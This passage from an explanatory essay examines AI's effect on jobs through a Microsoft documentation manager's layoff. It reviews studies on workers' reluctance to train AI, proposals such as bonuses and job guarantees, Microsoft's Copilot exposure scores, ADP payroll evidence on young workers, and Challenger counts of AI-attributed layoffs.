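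In an experiment closer to office work, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals solve a realistic problem from their own field, such as a customer's demand for a discount. Software then extracted reusable knowledge from their answers. When the knowledge was meant for human colleagues, 30 of 31 people agreed to share it, compared with 23 of 30 when it was meant for AI. Those who hesitated to share with AI worried about being replaced and losing control of how it would use their knowledge. The sample is small, but it is as notable as the gap that more than three-quarters were willing to teach an AI, at least when their own job didn't depend on the answer.

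Workers can withhold knowledge without openly refusing to share it. Trattner (2026), in *The question behind AI panic*, argues that workers may hide how much time AI saves them because working faster makes them look replaceable. Managers at the support company told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employers commonly raise performance targets once too many agents are meeting them, which gives workers a related reason for caution.

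Some employees also resist openly. In April 2026, while cutting about 10 percent of its workforce, Meta installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and by June the company had scaled it back, according to Gans and Landry's *Training Your Replacement* (2026).

Nothing suggests that Williams held anything back when she taught. But colleagues who read about her layoff may be less willing to volunteer to teach the next course. That could hurt Microsoft even if her teaching had nothing to do with the decision to lay her off.

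### Paying for the knowledge

Gans and Landry propose paying workers a bonus once the AI is trained. In their model, an employer keeps people working hard by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed. If training an AI will end the job, dismissal is a weaker threat and the employer has to pay even more. It may then train the AI more slowly than is efficient. The bonus removes the reason to delay, if workers trust the company to pay it.

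The worker in Gans and Landry's model gains from being replaced, whereas the workers in Cullen and colleagues' model can end up worse off. Workers have more power in the first model because the AI can't learn the job without their cooperation, while in the second, one person's records can partly stand in for another's. Many people at Microsoft could teach an introduction to writing with AI, so teaching it gave Williams little to bargain with. Her knowledge of Intune and Purview was probably harder to replace.

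The same issue affects proposals to let workers own the data their work produces. About 70 percent of the participants Cullen and colleagues asked wanted the right to sell their own data. But suppose two writers know the same things and a company needs only one of them to train an AI worth $100,000. Each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price falls towards zero. If they bargain together, the company can't train the AI without their agreement, so they can hold out for a share. In the model, collective ownership leaves both the company and the workers better off than without AI, though this assumes that the workers can agree among themselves.

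Employers can offer credit more easily than either of these. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a trial at a large consulting firm that invites about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half the teams, chosen at random, can earn recognition, better promotion prospects, and rights to the agent that they keep if they leave. The trial has no results yet. Its main measure is how many people sign up, so even a clear success wouldn't show that people who train an agent keep their jobs.

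### Job guarantees, redeployment and bargaining

A job guarantee deals with the fear more directly. In the model of Cullen and colleagues, workers hold back because the company can't commit to employing them in the future. If a company promised, for a fixed number of years, not to lay off anyone who trains an AI or teaches colleagues to use one, it would make part of that commitment. No field trial of such a guarantee for AI training has turned up, so the case for it rests on theory. A company that reorganises as often as Microsoft may also find the promise expensive and look for exceptions.

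A right to redeployment costs the employer less, since it protects the person's employment without preserving the job. Microsoft moved more than 4,000 people into new roles in the year to July 2026, but nothing public suggests that employees had a right to such a move. Research on earnings losses gives some indirect support for redeployment. If people lose income even when they find work at a similar firm, staying with the same employer should prevent some of that loss, partly because they can keep using skills that are useful only there. How much it prevents depends on the new role. A documentation manager who moves to another Microsoft product still knows how the company publishes its pages, but has to get to know a new group of engineers.

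Workers can also bargain over the technology. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild, the American actors' union, won a contract that bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent, as Cullen and colleagues note. Actors have an unusually strong position, though, because audiences recognise their faces. Meta's employees used a petition to get a programme scaled back, which is quicker than negotiating a contract but leaves the company free to try again.

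## What employment data and layoff counts show

If many people like Williams were losing their jobs because of AI, employment figures should eventually show it. But her occupation, technical writing, is small. The United States had 46,400 technical writers in 2025, according to *Technical Writers*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics career guide.

### The number of technical writers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of technical writers to grow about 1 percent in the ten years to 2035, reaching 46,700, compared with 3 percent growth for all occupations. It says new products will need explaining, but AI tools may slow growth by making each writer more productive. It also projects about 3,200 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

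O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* still gives 56,400 technical writers for 2024, 10,000 more than the official figure for the following year. This apparent 18 percent drop is probably not real. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 47,970 technical writers in May 2023, so the same comparison would mean the occupation grew by 18 percent just after ChatGPT became popular and then lost all of that growth. The 2023 figure leaves out the self-employed, which may explain part of the apparent rise.

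The way the Bureau collects its data also makes a sudden collapse unlikely. Its survey of occupations is probably the main basis for all three figures, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that the survey combines three years of responses. If the estimate were a simple three-year average, the newest year would have to be 30,000 lower than the year it replaced to lower the average by 10,000. The real method is more complicated but smooths changes in a similar way.

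For the same reason, the survey would be slow to show a real decline. The responses behind the May 2025 estimate go back to November 2022, and none are from 2026, when AI agents improved most. The official figures therefore can't show whether companies had begun to cut documentation jobs by the time Williams lost hers. She also might not have been counted as a technical writer, since she was a manager.

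### How Microsoft's researchers score occupations

Many studies use AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) calculated exposure scores from about 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a free public chatbot, between January and September 2024. All the authors worked at Microsoft, but nothing suggests that the company used the scores to choose whom to lay off.

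An AI model first compared each conversation with a list of 332 work activities from a US government database, such as explaining technical details. It did this twice, once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what Copilot did. An activity counts as covered if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of use. For each covered activity, the researchers estimated how often Copilot completed the task, and how often it could handle at least a moderate share of that kind of work. They then weighted each activity by its importance in the occupation:

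score = sum over covered activities of (weight × completion rate × scope share).

The published score averages the results for users' goals and Copilot's actions. An invented occupation with three activities shows how one side of the calculation works:

| Activity | Weight | Covered | Completion rate | Scope share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 0.5 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
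| Interviewing engineers | 0.3 | No | – | – | 0 |
| Checking pages | 0.2 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Score | | | | | 0.31 |

Technical writers scored 0.373, the 13th highest of all occupations. People had used Copilot for about 83 percent of the occupation's work, weighted by importance. Interpreters and translators came first with 0.492. Passenger attendants were just ahead of technical writers with 0.376. They score highly because much of their work consists of giving people information, but a chatbot can't do the physical parts of the job, such as helping people off a train, so the ranking shouldn't be read as a list of jobs that AI is about to take.

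Management occupations as a group scored only 0.13, so Williams's exposure depends heavily on whether she is classed as a writer or a manager. Her teaching complicates this further. Training people to use equipment or products was 16 times as common among the tasks Copilot performed as among the tasks its users were trying to do. Training and development managers rank higher than 88 percent of occupations on what Copilot did, but higher than only 45 percent on what users wanted help with. In these conversations, Copilot taught users much more often than it helped them teach others. That could make an introductory course less necessary, though answering one person's question is easier than persuading a room of engineers to change how they work.

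### Why exposure does not predict layoffs

The scores are only meaningful for comparing occupations, because they depend on how much use an activity needs to count as covered. Tomlinson and colleagues show that almost no workers would have half their work covered if the threshold were 1 percent of use, while almost all would if it were 0.01 percent. A score of 0.373 therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 37 percent of a technical writer's job.

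Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not show how employers will respond. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over one of bank tellers' main tasks. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. Software companies could respond to cheaper documentation by publishing more of it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines the Microsoft score with four others, states that its categories do not forecast employment or estimate how many workers AI will replace. The categories also don't distinguish between automation and augmentation. All five measures treat a job as a collection of separate tasks or abilities, so they miss cases where the other tasks depend on one. For example, a writer has to find out what a new feature does before AI can draft anything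 about it.

The Microsoft data are also old, since they come from a public chatbot in 2024. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a version of Copilot that people at more than a million companies use almost entirely for work. That is closer to Williams's situation, but the study still measures how people use AI, not whether they keep their jobs.

### Young workers and experienced workers

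Payroll records provide better evidence on that question. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. (Brynjolfsson was also an author of the customer-support study.) Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment changed in each after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

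Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing the two gives

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81,

so the young workers in exposed occupations were 19 percent below where they would have been if their employment had kept pace with that of their peers. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

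The table below shows the difference in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The last column adjusts for the share of each occupation's workers who have a college education. Williams, with 24 years at Microsoft, almost certainly belongs in one of the last two rows.

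| Age | Difference in growth, percentage points | Range | After adjusting for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −25 to −11 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −11 to +2 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −7 to +4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −6 to +6 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −3 to +9 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −7 to +5 | −2.9 |

For workers over 40, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The ranges still include a decline of several percent, and an average over hundreds of occupations could hide a larger decline in an occupation as small as technical writing.

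The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring. The rate at which they left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Rates of leaving have fallen at every age since 2022, which makes Williams's layoff look unusual, but these rates combine layoffs with resignations. People are less likely to resign when few firms are hiring, and a fall in resignations could hide an increase in layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one study, by Hyman and others, with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations in California.

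Experienced workers may be better protected because much of what they know isn't written down. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study, reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on documented knowledge and rose among experienced workers in those that rely more on knowledge gained through practice. Technical writing involves both kinds of knowledge. If this explanation is right, Williams's 24 years should have made her safer than a new writer, unless Microsoft no longer needed what she knew or didn't realise that it still did.

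### Whether AI caused the gap

The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported. Higher rates could hurt exposed occupations if those were in industries that depend on borrowing. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it is almost unchanged, at 17.8 points, after adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to rates.

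Education is a harder objection to answer, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also affect graduates more because it is good at what universities teach, and then the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The study is good evidence that young people in exposed occupations are doing worse, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

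Studies from other countries have mixed results:

- France: in October 2026, the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.
- Canada: according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.
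- Ireland: a government report found that AI had affected the labour market mainly through hiring and not by displacing existing workers, according to Gizmodo.

The Canadian result is the hardest to explain if AI is the main cause. If young people are also losing out in jobs that AI barely affects, a weak economy may explain much of the decline. An earlier Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), also found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of jobs' exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Mehdi and Frenette list other possible causes, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions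 with the United States.

Even so, none of these studies found that employers were mainly cutting experienced staff. An experienced worker who loses her job may still suffer from the slowdown in hiring, because she has to compete for the same scarce openings as everyone else. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations were increasingly struggling to find work.

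### What employers expect

Employment data record past changes, but companies can cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Genre and Parpais report that French firms in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the following three years while making them more productive. This makes it plausible that some are already leaving posts empty or planning cuts.

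However, the Banque de France (2026) reported in May that, among manufacturing and services firms surveyed in the euro area, those that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because successful firms may be able to afford both more AI and more staff. The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, since AI could reduce employment slightly overall while the firms that use it best take business from the others and grow.

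### How many layoffs employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the company's totals for November 2026, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, gives the number of cuts attributed to AI. The table's AI figures for October 2026 and for 2025 are calculated from that article's growth rates.

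| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 43,994 | At most 1,312 | At most 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | About 54,800 | About 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts for the year has roughly quadrupled, partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. Government cuts alone fell by 92 percent. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12 percent.

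The number of job cuts attributed to AI rose more than sixteenfold from October to November. AI's ability to do people's jobs did not improve that much in a month, so a few large announcements probably account for most of the rise. For example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply workforce by 2030. The Chinese article describes this as a plan to use automation, which may not involve generative AI in a factory or warehouse. Many of the affected workers will also keep their jobs for years.

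Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November, 16 percent more than a year earlier, although cuts across all industries fell by 41 percent. Williams's layoff fits that pattern better than it fits the payroll data. But technology companies also had reasons other than AI to cut staff, and most of the employers that cited AI for cuts in November were in other industries. "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies," Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

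The Challenger figures and the payroll study do not necessarily conflict. The United States has about 155 million jobs, so 142,393 cuts are less than 0.1 percent of them. Even if AI had caused every one, the effect would be too small to notice in overall employment. The Challenger figures also don't explain monthly changes in employment. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but that is the net change after all jobs gained and lost, whereas Challenger counts planned cuts, which companies may carry out later or abandon.

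New York State asks employers on its WARN form whether automation contributed to the layoff, so the answer is part of a legal filing and not just a press release. No current tally of the answers was found. A tally with very few "yes" answers would be hard to interpret, since an employer could answer "no" on the grounds that no machine had taken over a whole job.

### Do employers overstate or understate AI's role?

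Some critics think companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and Gizmodo reports that such companies have been accused of using it as a scapegoat. An employer that hired too many people or lost customers can present a layoff as a sign of progress, which investors may prefer. Some executives seem happy to talk about needing fewer people. PwC's chairman cited AI when explaining why the accounting firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people, and the heads of Shopify and Duolingo have told staff to consider AI before hiring anyone.

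Employment data give the critics some support. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasts the number of AI-attributed cuts with labour data that don't support it. The sudden jump in November also suggests that the label depends on what a few companies choose to announce. This indirect evidence shows that the attributions are unreliable, but not that any particular company was trying to please investors.

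Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) reports that 62 percent of people in France think AI puts jobs at risk, so a company that cites AI may anger customers as well as the staff it wants to use the tools. Employers can play down AI's role without lying, since a denial like Microsoft's in July can be true even if AI has taken over some tasks.

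There is less evidence that employers hide AI's role in layoffs than that some exaggerate it, partly because employers who say nothing give researchers less to study. But layoff counts would miss much of AI's effect even if every employer were honest. Most studies that find an effect find it in hiring, and layoff counts don't include people who were never hired.

Both sides may be right about different companies. A struggling firm gains from presenting cuts as modernisation. Microsoft had less need to impress investors that way because it was highly profitable and already spending heavily on AI. It may also have had a reason to play down AI's role, since it was asking its remaining employees to adopt the tools. If Microsoft misstated AI's role in its layoffs, it more likely understated it.

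### Why the counts can be wrong in both directions

A count of AI-attributed layoffs includes some that would have happened without AI and misses others that wouldn't have. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI and 550,117 to other causes. The true number depends on how many belong in the other group, as three invented scenarios show:

| Scenario | AI-attributed cuts that would have happened anyway | Other cuts that AI actually caused | Cuts caused by AI |
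|---|---|---|---|
| Employers mostly exaggerate | 75% | 2% | About 47,000 |
| The errors cancel out | 40% | 10% | About 140,000 |
| Employers mostly keep quiet | 10% | 20% | About 238,000 |

In the middle scenario, the total is almost exactly right, but the count misclassifies more than 100,000 individual layoffs. So even an accurate total wouldn't show whether AI caused a particular person's layoff. The 21 percent share doesn't establish a 21 percent chance that AI caused Williams's layoff.

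The counts also combine jobs lost because software does the work with jobs cut to save money for data centres, so more specific explanations would help. According to Human Resources Director, both Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data company Lightcast say that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes. For a documentation team, that could mean stating which pages AI now drafts, who checks them and how many hours each page used to take. Outsiders could then compare the claim with what the team publishes a year later.
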